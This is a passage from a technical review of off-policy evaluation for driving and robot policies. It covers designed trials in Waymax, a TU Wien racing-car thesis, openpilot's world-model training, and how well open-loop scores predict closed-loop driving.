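Trials that spent all their time in the cell would do better, with a total of about 1.06, but a car can't start in the middle of every difficult situation and has to drive to some of them. The recordings already in the archive also can't be changed, and they make up 95% of the combined data. The second cell holds 99.9% of recorded time, but the target policy spends only 90% of its time there, and no set of 50 trials can remove that excess.

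Li and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most a constant times Ψ/n if the estimated occupancies are close enough to the true ones. A smaller Ψ therefore lowers this upper bound, though not always the error itself.

### Designing the trials

A traffic scene has too many possible states to count one by one, so Li and colleagues describe each scene by 12 features measured relative to the car and group similar scenes into 40 clusters. Each scene belongs partly to each of its four nearest clusters. They sort the controls into a grid of five accelerations by five steering settings. The 1,000 combinations of cluster and action serve as the cells.

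The procedure then runs in three rounds, each using about a third of the trials:

1. Train five neural networks on all the trajectories collected so far, to predict how the car moves after each action.
2. Let the target policy drive 200 times inside each network, and count how much time it spends in each cell.
3. Find the allocation of trial time that makes the mismatch as small as possible.
4. Turn that allocation into a driving policy, the *probe*, and run it in Waymax.
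5. Add the new trajectories to the data and start again.

After the last round, Li and colleagues retrain the networks, re-estimate the occupancies, and apply marginal importance sampling to the recordings and trials together. The trajectories generated by the networks help set the weights, but all the rewards come from Waymax.

In step 3, let x be the share of trial time in each cell, A the recorded and trial time already accumulated there, and B the number of trials in the round. Leaving out a small correction for the finite length of a run, the problem is to choose x to minimise

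Σ d² / (A + Bx + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The allocation must also satisfy a balance condition. The time in each cluster has to equal the time that comes from runs starting there plus the time that comes from arrivals out of other clusters, with later arrivals discounted. The sum is convex in x and the balance condition is linear, so the problem has no false minima, and standard software can find the best allocation for the estimated occupancies. The probe then chooses each action in proportion to its share of the time allotted to that cluster.

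The quality of the first round depends on how well networks trained only on human driving predict which situations the target policy would enter. If they wrongly predict that the policy never enters some situation, the design won't aim a trial at it. Later rounds can correct the mistake if the trials happen to come close to that situation.

The cells can also hide gaps. The action grid spans the 1st to the 99th percentile of human controls, and anything outside that range goes into the nearest cell. If the policy brakes harder than almost any human, the estimate treats that braking like firm human braking. Li and colleagues' theory includes an error term for cells that mix situations with different rewards, and this term doesn't shrink with more data. They also acknowledge that the theory assumes the cells are chosen without reference to the data used in the estimate, whereas here the same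 recordings are used for both.

### What the audit found

Li and colleagues ran the target policy once in every evaluation scene and took the average result as the correct answer. They repeated the audit 50 times for each combination of recordings and trials. The table gives the root mean squared error, the typical distance between the estimate and the correct answer. The random trials follow the human driver 80% of the time and otherwise choose a control at random.

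| Recordings | Trials | Recordings alone | With random trials | With target policy's own runs | With designed trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0382 | 0.0357 | 0.0311 | 0.0248 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.0380 | 0.0341 | 0.0287 | 0.0188 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.0382 | 0.0314 | 0.0234 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0383 | 0.0285 | 0.0188 | 0.0143 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.0386 | 0.0251 | 0.0144 | 0.0139 |
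| 2,000 | 100 | 0.0377 | 0.0300 | 0.0207 | 0.0113 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.0403 | 0.0288 | 0.0155 | 0.0172 |

Per-decision importance sampling and doubly robust estimation do not appear because their errors were above 10 in every setting. With a penalty of 1 point, a car that committed a violation at all 80 steps would score only about −10, so these estimates were useless. Li and colleagues call them numerically unstable. The instability probably came from multiplying the weights together, and was made worse by having to guess the probability of each human action.

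With marginal importance sampling, increasing the recordings from 500 to 2,000 reduced the error only from 0.0403 to 0.0377. Adding 50 designed trials to 1,000 recordings reduced the error from 0.0382 to 0.0113, which was lower than the error with 200 runs of the target policy.

The error from recordings alone is almost entirely bias. If the 50 estimates had scattered randomly around the right answer, the reported error of 0.0382 would be uncertain by about 0.004. The reported uncertainty is 0.0005, so the estimates must all have been off by nearly the same amount. A plausible reason is that human drivers hardly ever incur a penalty. The estimate would then be close to zero however the recordings are weighted, and the error would be close to the policy's whole value.

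Li and colleagues do not state the driving policy's true value, but their other simulated task shows the same pattern. In a small grid world where the target policy is worth 3.016 points, 100 recordings that seldom reach the goal gave a typical error of 2.97, almost as large as the value itself. If the same thing happened with the cars, the driving policy is worth about −0.04, and the best estimates in the table are still off by more than a quarter of that. An engineer who bootstrapped the recordings would get a narrow interval that misses the true value.

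Two rows are less favourable to the method. With 1,000 recordings, 100 designed trials did worse than 50, and 200 did little better than 100. With 500 recordings, 100 runs of the target policy gave a lower error than 100 designed trials (0.0155 against 0.0172). Both differences are small enough to be chance, since the reported uncertainties are between 0.0009 and 0.0018. But errors that stop falling as trials are added also suggest a remaining bias, perhaps from the coarse cells or the learned networks. Li and colleagues offer no explanation.

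With 100 runs of the target policy, the error rose from 0.0155 to 0.0207 as the recordings grew from 500 to 2,000, presumably because the extra human driving diluted the relevant data. The recordings may not have helped at all. The table omits the simplest use of a trial budget, which is to let the target policy drive and average its returns without weights. If the policy's value is about −0.04 and every return lies between −1 and 0, the average of 200 runs would have a typical error of at most 0.014, about the same as the error from 200 designed trials.

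### Whether the other road users react

Li and colleagues write that they audit the policy "against real traffic", but they don't say whether that traffic responds to the car. The software they used strongly suggests that it does not. Charraut and colleagues evaluate policies mainly with other road users replaying their recorded movements. They left Waymax's reactive mode out of their experiments because its cars continue straight at the end of their recorded path, even where the road bends, and cars that should stay parked drive off.

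Waymax has the same default. According to Waymo's *Multi-agent Simulation* tutorial, any object that no program controls repeats its recorded behaviour. The *waymax.env* documentation describes an environment for testing a single car, with no simulated drivers unless the user adds them. Li and colleagues' networks predict only the movement of the car under test, which makes sense if everything else repeats its recorded behaviour.

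A replayed car will drive through a stopped vehicle, as a demonstration on Waymo's *Waymax* page shows. If the policy drives more slowly than the human did, the car behind runs into it. Charraut and colleagues therefore count collisions that were the policy's fault separately. Their soft actor-critic policy collided in 1.74% of scenes but was at fault in only 1.17%. The penalty that Li and colleagues describe does not separate collisions by fault, so perhaps a third of the collisions in their audit would result more from the replay than from the policy.

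The choice of traffic can change the result substantially. Fu and colleagues trained a policy among replayed cars. It collided in 8.67% of scenes when tested among replayed cars and in 4.91% when the other cars braked for it. Replay also makes the audit easier than a road test, because the car cannot disturb the traffic in any trial.

### From the simulator to a road

The audit also cannot find errors in cameras or lidar, because Waymax gives the policy the exact position of everything around it. Waymax's bicycle model has no friction, so the simulated car handles the same on wet and dry roads.

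The recordings of human driving contain errors. When Fu and colleagues replayed reconstructed human controls in Waymax, the car overlapped another object in 0.62% of scenes and left the road in 0.34%. They attribute this to noise in the data. In 1,000 recordings, that amounts to about ten false violations, in an archive with hardly any real ones. Acceleration is especially sensitive to noise, since an error of 0.1 metres per second in one frame's speed becomes an error of 1 metre per second squared. Human drivers also react to horns and turn signals, which V-Max does not give to the policy. If drivers brake because of a horn, the recordings will show them braking for a danger with no visible cause.

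An estimate from one archive also applies only to similar traffic. A V-Max policy trained on Waymo's data completed 97.3% of Waymo's test scenes without a violation, but 87.7% of the test scenes from nuPlan, another driving dataset, where it left the road about three times as often.

The value is a poor guide to crashes, even for an average. If a run ends at the first violation, a policy that crashed five seconds into every scene would score about −0.005, less than half the typical error of the best estimate in the table in magnitude. The mismatch measure also doesn't account for rewards. Suppose every crash occurs in a cell that takes up 0.01% of the target policy's time and 0.001% of the recorded time. That cell contributes only 0.001 to Ψ, so the design gives almost no priority to visiting it. Li and colleagues leave the design of trials for the worst outcomes to future work.

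The audit also does not supply the lower confidence bound that Radi and colleagues' deployment rule requires. The errors in the table are known only because running the policy gave the right answer. Li and colleagues prove a general upper bound on the mean squared error of their adaptive method, but it is far too loose to use here. With 1,050 trajectories, penalties of 1 and the driving study's settings, one term of the bound alone exceeds 100 billion.

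On a real road, the trials would also be dangerous. A probe is a separate policy designed to put the car into situations that the new policy would enter but human drivers mostly avoided, and nothing in the design problem discourages collisions along the way. Engineers could add a limit on the expected penalty, and the problem would remain convex because the expected penalty is linear in the time allotted to each cell. But they would need to know the penalties in the cells where they have the least data. A safety driver could take over when a trial looked dangerous, but each intervention would end the trial just before the outcome that the auditors wanted to observe.

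## Predicting how policies will race on a real model car

*Deep Off-Policy Evaluation with Autonomous Racing Cars*, a diploma thesis at TU Wien (Kresse, 2024), checks its estimates against a physical car, whereas the audit by Li and colleagues used a simulator. Kresse recorded 40 policies driving a one-tenth-scale racing car, used the recordings to estimate how well 15 other policies would perform, and compared the estimates with real runs of those 15.

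Kresse wanted a test that would reveal when a policy has learned to exploit its simulator, which a test in the same simulator cannot do. But all 55 of his policies are hand-written controllers with different settings, and none was learned. The experiment therefore tests whether OPE predicts real performance better than a simulator does, but not whether OPE would expose a neural network that had overfitted to its simulator.

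### The car, the track and the policies

The car is an F1TENTH, a standard platform for racing research. It carries a motion sensor, a lidar that scans 270 degrees, and a small computer that estimates the car's position by matching lidar readings to a map. It drove alone at 0.5 to 5 metres per second on one indoor track, whose map covered about 10 by 8 metres. The policy adjusted the target speed and steering angle 20 times a second.

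Kresse used two well-known controllers. Follow-the-Gap steers towards the middle of the largest opening that the lidar detects. Pure Pursuit steers towards a point on a precomputed racing line, a set distance ahead of the car. He made 12 versions of Follow-the-Gap and 43 of Pure Pursuit by varying settings such as speed, racing line and look-ahead distance. He also added random noise to every action to meet the minimum coverage condition for importance sampling.

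Each run started near one of ten points on the track and lasted at most 250 steps, or 12.5 seconds. To protect the hardware, the car braked and the run ended when the lidar measured less than 30 centimetres of clear space ahead, or when the operator stepped in. These stops counted as crashes. Of the 1,305 runs, 702 ended early, after an average of about 5.5 seconds. The 480 runs available to the estimators add up to 66 minutes of driving. Each of the 15 test policies drove another 48 to 90 runs, and its average reward in those runs was treated as its true value.

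Kresse scored every run with four rewards, all with γ equal to 0.99. The progress reward gives points for distance covered along the track, and two others give points for gentle steering and for reaching checkpoints. The lifetime reward, the closest of the four to a measure of safety, gives 1 point for every step before a crash. Under the lifetime reward, a full run scores 91.9 points and a run that crashes after five seconds scores 63.4, so a policy that crashed then in a quarter of its runs would average about 7 points less than one that never crashed.

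The true values also contain some sampling error. If a policy crashed after five seconds in half its runs, the average of 50 runs would have a standard error of about 2 points.

### Estimating, ranking and picking

Engineers may want to know how good a policy is, how several policies compare, or only which one is best. An estimator can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, so Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) proposed a separate measure for each in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, and Kresse adopted all three.

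The *mean absolute error* is the average distance between estimated and true values. The *rank correlation* compares the estimated order with the true one, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For n policies without ties, it is

1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a policy's estimated and true rank. *Regret* is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy with the highest estimate.

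In the following invented example, a policy's value is the percentage of runs it completes without a crash. X, Y and Z are three estimators.

| | True value | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 95 | 99 | 90 | 96 |
| Policy B | 90 | 97 | 93 | 55 |
| Policy C | 80 | 93 | 78 | 70 |
| Policy D | 60 | 85 | 62 | 85 |
| Mean absolute error | | 12.3 | 3.0 | 17.8 |
| Rank correlation | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
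| Regret | | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Estimator X ranks all four policies correctly but overstates the safety of every one. For example, policy A crashes in 5% of its runs, five times the rate X predicts. Estimator Y has by far the smallest errors, but an engineer who relied on it would pick B instead of A, the best policy. Estimator Z correctly ranks A first but puts D, the most dangerous policy, second.

A good ranking is enough to decide which of 50 candidate policies deserve a real test, but Radi and colleagues' deployment rule requires an estimate of a new policy's value, which it compares with that of the controller already in use. A ranking can't show whether any candidate is safe enough to deploy, because even the least dangerous one may be too dangerous.

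### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) learns a function Q(s, a), the discounted reward that the target policy would collect after an initial action a in state s. This equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. FQE uses the relation to turn recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′) into a series of regressions:

Qₖ₊₁ = argmin_Q Σ [ r + γQₖ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]², with a′ drawn from π(·|s′)

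If the run ended at s′, the regression target is r alone. Starting from Q₀ = 0, after the first round Q predicts the reward of one step, and each further round extends the prediction by another step. The policy's estimated value is the average of Q(s₁, a₁) over the starting states, with a₁ drawn from the target policy.

FQE uses the action a chosen by the recorded driver and the action a′ chosen by the target policy, so it doesn't need the probabilities of the recorded actions or a product of importance weights.

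The weak point is Qₖ(s′, a′). If the recordings contain nothing like action a′ in state s′, the network has to guess, no data correct the guess, and it becomes part of the target for the step before. Suppose that each regression overstates the value by 0.1 points wherever the target policy goes. The error at step t is then

eₜ = 0.1 + γeₜ₊₁

which adds up to 9.2 points over 250 steps. On a race track, faster recorded cars may have made more progress in every bend. The network may then assign a high value to entering a bend at a speed that no recorded car tried, although the car would slide into the wall.

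Thin coverage is also a problem because the regression gives little weight to errors in situations that are rare in the recordings, even if the target policy encounters them often.

FQE also needs recordings of failure. If the only reward is a penalty for crashing and no recorded run contains a crash, every regression target is zero and every policy gets a perfect score. Kresse's data avoid this problem because 285 of the 480 recorded runs ended early, but an archive of ordinary motorway merges would have it.

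### Learning the car's dynamics

Abdelwahed and colleagues also tried model-based evaluation, which runs the target policy inside a learned model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors can accumulate. If every prediction put the car 2 millimetres too far to the same side, its predicted position would be off by half a metre after 250 steps, more than the 30 centimetres at which a run ends.

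In the plainest version, a network predicts the whole next state directly. Kresse improved on this by combining ideas from earlier work. One is to predict the change in the state:

s′ = s + Δt [ A(s̃, a)s + B(s̃, a)a ]

Here Δt is a twentieth of a second, A and B are matrices produced by neural networks, and s̃ is the state with position and heading set to zero. Zeroing these encourages the networks to learn how the car handles anywhere on the track, instead of learning each place separately. Another option is to predict the parts of the state one at a time, so each prediction can use the earlier ones. Kresse also trained the networks to output a margin of uncertainty and averaged the predictions of five networks.

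The networks have less to learn because they predict only position, heading and velocities. A program computes the lidar readings from the map, and the rewards and the rule for ending a run are already known. This works because the track is empty and its walls are fixed.

The simulated runs use only the average predicted state and ignore the uncertainty around it. If the car occasionally skids for reasons that the state does not include, the simulation will leave those skids out.

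### Importance weights when runs end early

On this track, importance sampling would make a policy look far worse than it is, because the estimate would depend almost entirely on runs that crash early, even after dividing by the sum of the weights. A run's weight is the product of one ratio per step, so an early crash leaves fewer ratios to multiply. If every ratio were 0.5, a run of ten steps would have a weight of about 0.001, while a run of 250 steps would have a weight below 10⁻⁷⁵. Kresse describes even 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as an unrealistically high weight for a full run.

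Kresse's new estimator, termination-aware per-decision weighted importance sampling (TPDWIS), handles survival separately from reward. At each step, it compares only the runs that are still going:

V(π) ≈ Σₜ Sₜ γᵗ⁻¹ × [ Σᵢ ρᵢ,₁:ₜ rᵢ,ₜ / Σᵢ ρᵢ,₁:ₜ ]

Both inner sums cover only runs that last at least t steps. The factor Sₜ is the estimated chance that the target policy gets that far:

Sₜ = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ₋₁)

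where hₖ is the weighted share of runs that end at step k, among those that reached it. Medical statisticians estimate survival in the same way with the Kaplan–Meier method, though without these weights.

Kresse argues that TPDWIS is consistent, meaning its error approaches zero as the number of recordings grows without limit. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy with 480 recordings, because when weights differ by many powers of ten, one or two recorded runs can still determine almost the whole average. The estimate then amounts to the reward of whichever recorded policy drove most like the target.

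### OPE against the simulator

Kresse compared more than 20 OPE methods with F1TENTH's own simulator, and the table shows a selection. Errors and regret are in reward points. The last learned model in the table combines all of Kresse's improvements.

| Method | Progress: rank correlation | Error | Regret | Lifetime: rank correlation | Error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | −0.22 | 9.9 | 17.0 | −0.36 | 22.3 | 14.6 |
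| Plain learned model | 0.36 | 17.6 | 12.7 | 0.08 | 23.9 | 12.9 |
| Improved learned models | 0.81 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.71 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| FQE, predicting a distribution of returns | 0.75 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.67 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.31 | 19.9 | 16.5 | −0.37 | 43.0 | 20.2 |
| TPDWIS | 0.81 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.45 | 7.2 | 0.0 |

The best OPE methods clearly beat the simulator, but the plain learned model and weighted importance sampling both had larger errors than the simulator on these two rewards. Doubly robust combinations of FQE and importance weights mostly did no better than FQE alone.

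On the lifetime reward, TPDWIS picked the best policy even though its rank correlation was only 0.45, while FQE ranked the policies better but picked a worse one. Regret depends only on which policy a method picks, so misjudging one policy can change it completely. On the reward for gentle steering, TPDWIS had a regret of 17 points and the improved learned models had almost none.

Fifteen policies is a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for a rank correlation of 0.81 runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, and for the simulator's −0.22 it runs from about −0.7 to 0.3. The gap between the best methods and the simulator is probably real, but how the best methods rank against each other is uncertain. Kresse also developed his improvements on the same track and car used for the comparison, which may have favoured those improvements.

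An error of 7 points on the lifetime reward is hard to judge because the comparison includes no simple baseline, such as giving every policy the same score. The error equals the difference in reward between a policy that never crashes and one that crashes after five seconds in about a quarter of its runs. An estimate with this much error can help sort racing controllers, but it could not establish that a car is safe.

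OPE also did not save driving time in this experiment. Running all 15 test policies once from each of the ten starting points would take at most 31 minutes, less than half the length of the recordings. For a policy that crashed after five seconds in half its runs, the average of ten real runs would have a standard error of 4.5 points, so this short test might have been as accurate as the best OPE estimates. OPE is worthwhile when the recordings already exist, when there are many candidates, or when each crash is expensive.

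Kresse could reuse one learned model for every policy, whereas FQE needed a new network for each policy and reward, and each network took two to four hours to train. Training networks for all 15 policies under all four rewards would take 120 to 240 hours, not counting repeat runs to check the results.

### Why the simulator ranked policies backwards

Two groups of controllers account for much of the simulator's failure. Pure Pursuit controllers that aimed at a point only a short distance ahead drove smoothly in the simulator, but on the real car they swerved from side to side and often crashed. Kresse links the swerving to delays between sensing and steering, which the simulator lacks. Fast Follow-the-Gap controllers crashed much sooner in the simulator than on the track. He suspects that simulator settings such as tyre friction did not match the real car.

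The comparison favors the learned models over the simulator. The learned models had 66 minutes of data from the car itself, while Kresse left the simulator's more than 15 adjustable parameters at their default values to reproduce what a typical user would do. If he had tuned the simulator on the same recordings, the gap might have been much smaller.

Tests on other robots suggest that a well-matched simulator can predict real results. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports a test called SIMPLER on six checkpoints (saved networks) for controlling a Google robot. The networks' success in a simulator adjusted to look like the real scene had an average correlation of 0.924 with their real success, while their accuracy in reproducing recorded actions had a correlation of only 0.308.

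Racing may be unusually hard to simulate because the car operates close to the limits of its grip. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) uses the term "performance flip" for cases where policies rank differently in simulation than in reality. It recommends that researchers publish the distribution of delays in their systems as well as lap times.

### Earlier benchmarks in simulation

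Before Kresse's thesis, the main comparisons of OPE methods used simulated tasks. Cameron Voloshin and colleagues (2021) tested 33 methods in eight environments, from tiny artificial problems to Mountain Car and an Atari racing game. According to Kresse's summary, no method was consistently best, and performance depended on the environment and on how far the target policy differed from the one that produced the recorded data. FQE was often among the best, particularly with little data. A plain learned model did worst because its small errors accumulated.

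DOPE, the benchmark by Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, covers harder control problems, including a simulated humanoid body with 21 controlled joints. Each task has 10 to 96 target policies, and each policy's true value comes from at least 1,000 simulated episodes. In one half of the benchmark, the recordings cover the task well and the target policies were learned from the same data. In the other half, the recordings come from sources such as random movement and human operators and cover the task less evenly, and the target policies were trained separately. FQE and learned models generally did best. Importance sampling was at a disadvantage because DOPE does not provide the probabilities of the recorded actions, so methods have to estimate them, whereas Kresse's controllers supplied the exact probabilities.

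His results agree with both benchmarks about FQE. They also suggest why the two benchmarks disagree about learned models. On the same car and data, a plain model ranked policies poorly and an improved one ranked them best. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) still used DOPE to test new models, and named an energy-based transition model, another kind of learned dynamics, as the strongest method on it. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) also used simulated control tasks.

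### Robot arms with cameras

Alex Irpan and colleagues proposed off-policy classification in 2019 for robotic grasping. It scores a policy by how well its Q-values separate actions in successful recorded attempts from other actions. It can rank policies that take camera images as input, but it does not estimate their success rates.

*RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) estimates actual returns from images. It combines FQE with a vision network already trained on other images, and a second model labels each recorded attempt as a success or failure. On simulated tasks of up to 520 steps, its estimates had an error of 5.63%, compared with 54.4% for the best competing method, which ran the policy inside generated video of what the robot would see. They report that FQE also had the smaller error on a physical SO-101 robot arm.

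This reverses the order at the top of Kresse's table, where learned models did slightly better than FQE on most measures. The results probably differ because Kresse's networks had to predict the motion of one car among fixed walls, while a video model has to generate every image, and its errors accumulate over hundreds of steps.

The human demonstrations in one of the simulated test suites contain only successes, so Deng and colleagues added 25 attempts per task by partly trained policies. Such policies can fail without harm in a simulator, but doing the same on a motorway would mean letting them attempt real merges.

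## Policies whose actions change what happens next: openpilot and a merging car

Engineers can also run a new policy on recorded camera images and measure how far its outputs differ from what the human driver did, which is simpler than estimating the policy's value. In this *open-loop* test, the next image is the same whatever the policy outputs. In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's actions move the car, on a road or in a simulator, and so affect what the policy sees next. A policy can match human drivers closely in an open-loop test and still leave its lane as soon as it controls a car.

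### What comma.ai means by off-policy evaluation

Comma.ai makes openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program for production cars. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) compared three policies for it. Each policy takes images from two cameras and outputs a path curvature and an acceleration, but the comparison covered only steering.

Goff and colleagues ran each policy on 1,500 one-minute recordings kept out of training, and averaged the absolute differences between the trajectory the policy planned at each moment and the one the human drove. They call this off-policy evaluation. It measures how closely a policy resembles a human driver, so a policy that drove better than the human would get a worse score than one that copied the human exactly. Unlike off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning, it does not estimate the policy's value, and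 it does not predict where the car would have gone under the policy's control.

All three policies learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning. One learned only from recordings of human driving. The other two learned in simulators, in situations that their own steering had produced. At each simulated step, a teacher network used the later part of the recording to plan a path back to where the human driver was a few seconds later. The policy learned to choose the same action as the teacher without access to that part of the recording. The training software is modeled on a reinforcement-learning system, with many simulated drivers sending their experience to one central learner, but it uses no reward.

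The reprojective simulator estimates the distance to everything in a recorded image and redraws the scene from a slightly different position. It treats the scene as static, so a neighbouring driver never reacts. Goff and colleagues usually keep the shift below 4 metres because the image degrades as the shift grows. A policy can also exploit flaws in the redrawn image to infer its position. The other simulator is a world model, a network trained on up to 400,000 minutes of driving video to generate the next image from earlier images and the car's movement.

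Goff and colleagues then ran closed-loop tests in a third simulator, MetaDrive. In 24 tests, the car started slightly out of position and had to settle where a human would drive in the lane. In another 20, it started with similar errors and had to complete a lane change.

| | Trained on recordings | Trained in the reprojective simulator | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory error on recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
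| Lane-position tests passed | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Lane changes completed | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The policy with the lowest trajectory error on recordings failed most of the driving tests, while the policy with the highest error, 9% above the lowest, failed only one. This gap is far too large to be chance, but the differences in trajectory error are small and are reported without margins of uncertainty. The two policies trained in simulators were also trained with delayed steering and wind, so practice at recovering from mistakes may not explain the whole gap.

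### How a small steering error grows

Suppose a policy drives at 25 metres per second on a straight road and always steers slightly left, along a curve with a radius of 2 kilometres. Its curvature error is κ = 0.0005 per metre. After a distance s, the car has moved sideways by about

y = κs²/2

This is 16 centimetres after one second, 63 centimetres after two and 2.5 metres after four. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line after 2.3 seconds.

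In an open-loop test, the car never drifts, because each recorded image shows the road from the human driver's position. The measured error stays at 0.0005 per metre however long the recording lasts.

Another policy might make errors of the same size, but randomly to the left or right, 20 times a second. These errors mostly cancel, so after four seconds the car is typically about 30 centimetres off course. The policy's average absolute error is still identical to that of the one that leaves the lane, so both get the same score.

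A policy with a constant bias can still keep the car near the centre if it also steers back towards it. Suppose it adds 0.002 per metre of curvature for every metre that the car is off centre, and straightens the car as it returns. The car then settles 25 centimetres off centre, where the correction balances the bias. But if the human driver in the recordings usually stays within 5 centimetres of the centre, the correction is rarely above 0.0001 per metre. A policy that has never learned to make this correction therefore scores only slightly worse in an open-loop test. This probably explains much of the failure in MetaDrive, where every test began with the car out of position.

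Guillen-Perez (2025), in *From Imitation to Optimization*, found a similar weakness using Waymo's recordings. His best network trained by imitation predicted human actions with low error, but succeeded in only 17.3% of 1,000 closed-loop scenes in Waymax and collided in 31.1%. He then trained the same kind of network on the same data by offline reinforcement learning, with a method that assigns low values to actions missing from the recordings. It succeeded in 54.4% of scenes and collided in 4.1%. He does not give the second policy's error in predicting human actions, so we can't tell whether an open-loop score would have ranked the two policies wrongly.

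### Openpilot on the road

The field data cover only the two policies trained in simulators, so no road test confirms that the policy trained on recordings would have steered badly. Over about two months, 500 openpilot users made 47,047 trips with the policy trained in the reprojective simulator and 40,026 with the one trained in the world model. The system was active for 48.10% of the distance with the first policy and 52.49% with the second. A conventional cruise control handled the speed.

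These percentages show that people were willing to use both policies. They are weak evidence of safety, because the driver has to supervise openpilot and can switch it off when traffic gets difficult. Goff and colleagues do not report the rate of crashes or emergency takeovers per kilometre, or explain how they divided the trips between the policies. If one policy happened to do more motorway driving, that alone could account for a difference of four percentage points.

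### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, made an early systematic comparison. They trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, a simulator of urban driving, and saved each one at several stages of training. They then compared steering error on recordings with the share of trips completed in a town and weather that the networks had not met in training. Among the half with the lowest errors, the correlation between mean squared steering error and success was only 0.39, ignoring its sign. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts the other exactly along a straight line.)

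Improving the recordings raised the correlation more than improving the formula did. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 with two extra cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right. These recordings contain views that a car would have after drifting off course, so they cover more of the situations that the policy would create for itself. The best alternative formula counted how often the network confused left, right and straight ahead, and it reached 0.65 with the original recordings.

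Two of the networks had similar average steering errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A large error that lasts only a moment has little effect on an average over hours of driving.

Even the better formulas may work less well elsewhere. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) retested two that Codevilla and colleagues had proposed and found correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with a broader driving score. Codevilla and colleagues had tested steering alone, supplying every network with the correct throttle and brake. The 2025 paper's new measure, which gives weight to the policy's uncertainty, reached 0.69.

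### Scoring the consequences of a plan

Later benchmarks measure what a plan would lead to instead of its distance from the human's path. One reason is that several plans can be equally safe. If a human overtakes a parked van early, a policy that does so a second later gets a large displacement error, even though its plan is fine. Another reason is that much recorded driving is easy. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), about three quarters of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used dataset, involve driving straight ahead. A "blind" network that receives only the car's own motion can match the best displacement errors there.

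The NAVSIM benchmark gives the policy real camera and lidar data from one moment and asks for a four-second plan. A simple simulator carries out the whole plan while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The policy receives no further images. The score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. The other terms measure progress (EP), time to a possible collision (TTC) and comfort (C), each from 0 to 1. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores 0.92, and a plan that hits a pedestrian scores 0.

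*NAVSIM* also removes easy scenes. A car that keeps its speed and direction scores 79% on the unfiltered data, against 91% for the human drivers. On the filtered scenes, it scores 22% and the humans score 95%.

A four-second plan that starts from the human driver's position still cannot show whether a policy recovers from its own mistakes. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) added a second stage to test this in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Before testing any policy, they reconstruct each recorded scene in three dimensions and render new camera images from viewpoints around where the human driver was after four seconds. The viewpoints are spaced every half metre up to 2 metres to either side, and every 5 metres along the stretch of road the car could have reached.

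The policy first plans from the real images, and the simulator carries out the plan to an endpoint x̂. This time the other vehicles react to the car, although pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements. The policy then plans again from each rendered viewpoint xᵢ and receives a score sᵢ. The second-stage score is

s₂ = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / 2σ²)

and the final score is the first-stage score times s₂. The weights have a similar purpose to importance weights, since situations close to where the policy would have taken the car count most. With the default σ² of 0.1, and if positions are in metres, a viewpoint half a metre from the endpoint has a weight of 0.29 and one a metre away has 0.007. Almost all the weight therefore goes to the nearest viewpoint, which may be more than 2 metres away along the road.

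Cao and colleagues compared these scores with the results of eight-second closed-loop runs in nuPlan, another simulator, for 83 planning programs. The correlation was 0.89 when the scores used both stages and 0.83 when they used one. Displacement error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score.

All 83 programs received exact positions and maps instead of camera images, because nuPlan does not simulate cameras. The correlation therefore does not show whether a policy reacts to a rendered image as it would to a real one. The programs also ranged from ones that never change the car's speed or direction to strong planners. Such a wide range tends to raise a correlation, and two good policies are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

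### A 2026 comparison across benchmarks

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight systems evaluated on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short routes in CARLA. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, but with only eight systems the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.5 to 0.98.

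For displacement error, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven systems. A perfect predictor would reach −1, because lower errors are better. The seven pairs of numbers in their table give −0.14 instead. Both results are too uncertain to establish much alone, but they agree with the larger comparison by Cao and colleagues.

SafeDrive is an exception that matters for safety. It had the best NAVSIM subscores for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and ranked third overall on NAVSIM, but came fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the version of the closed-loop score used in this comparison leaves those penalties out, so the cause is uncertain.

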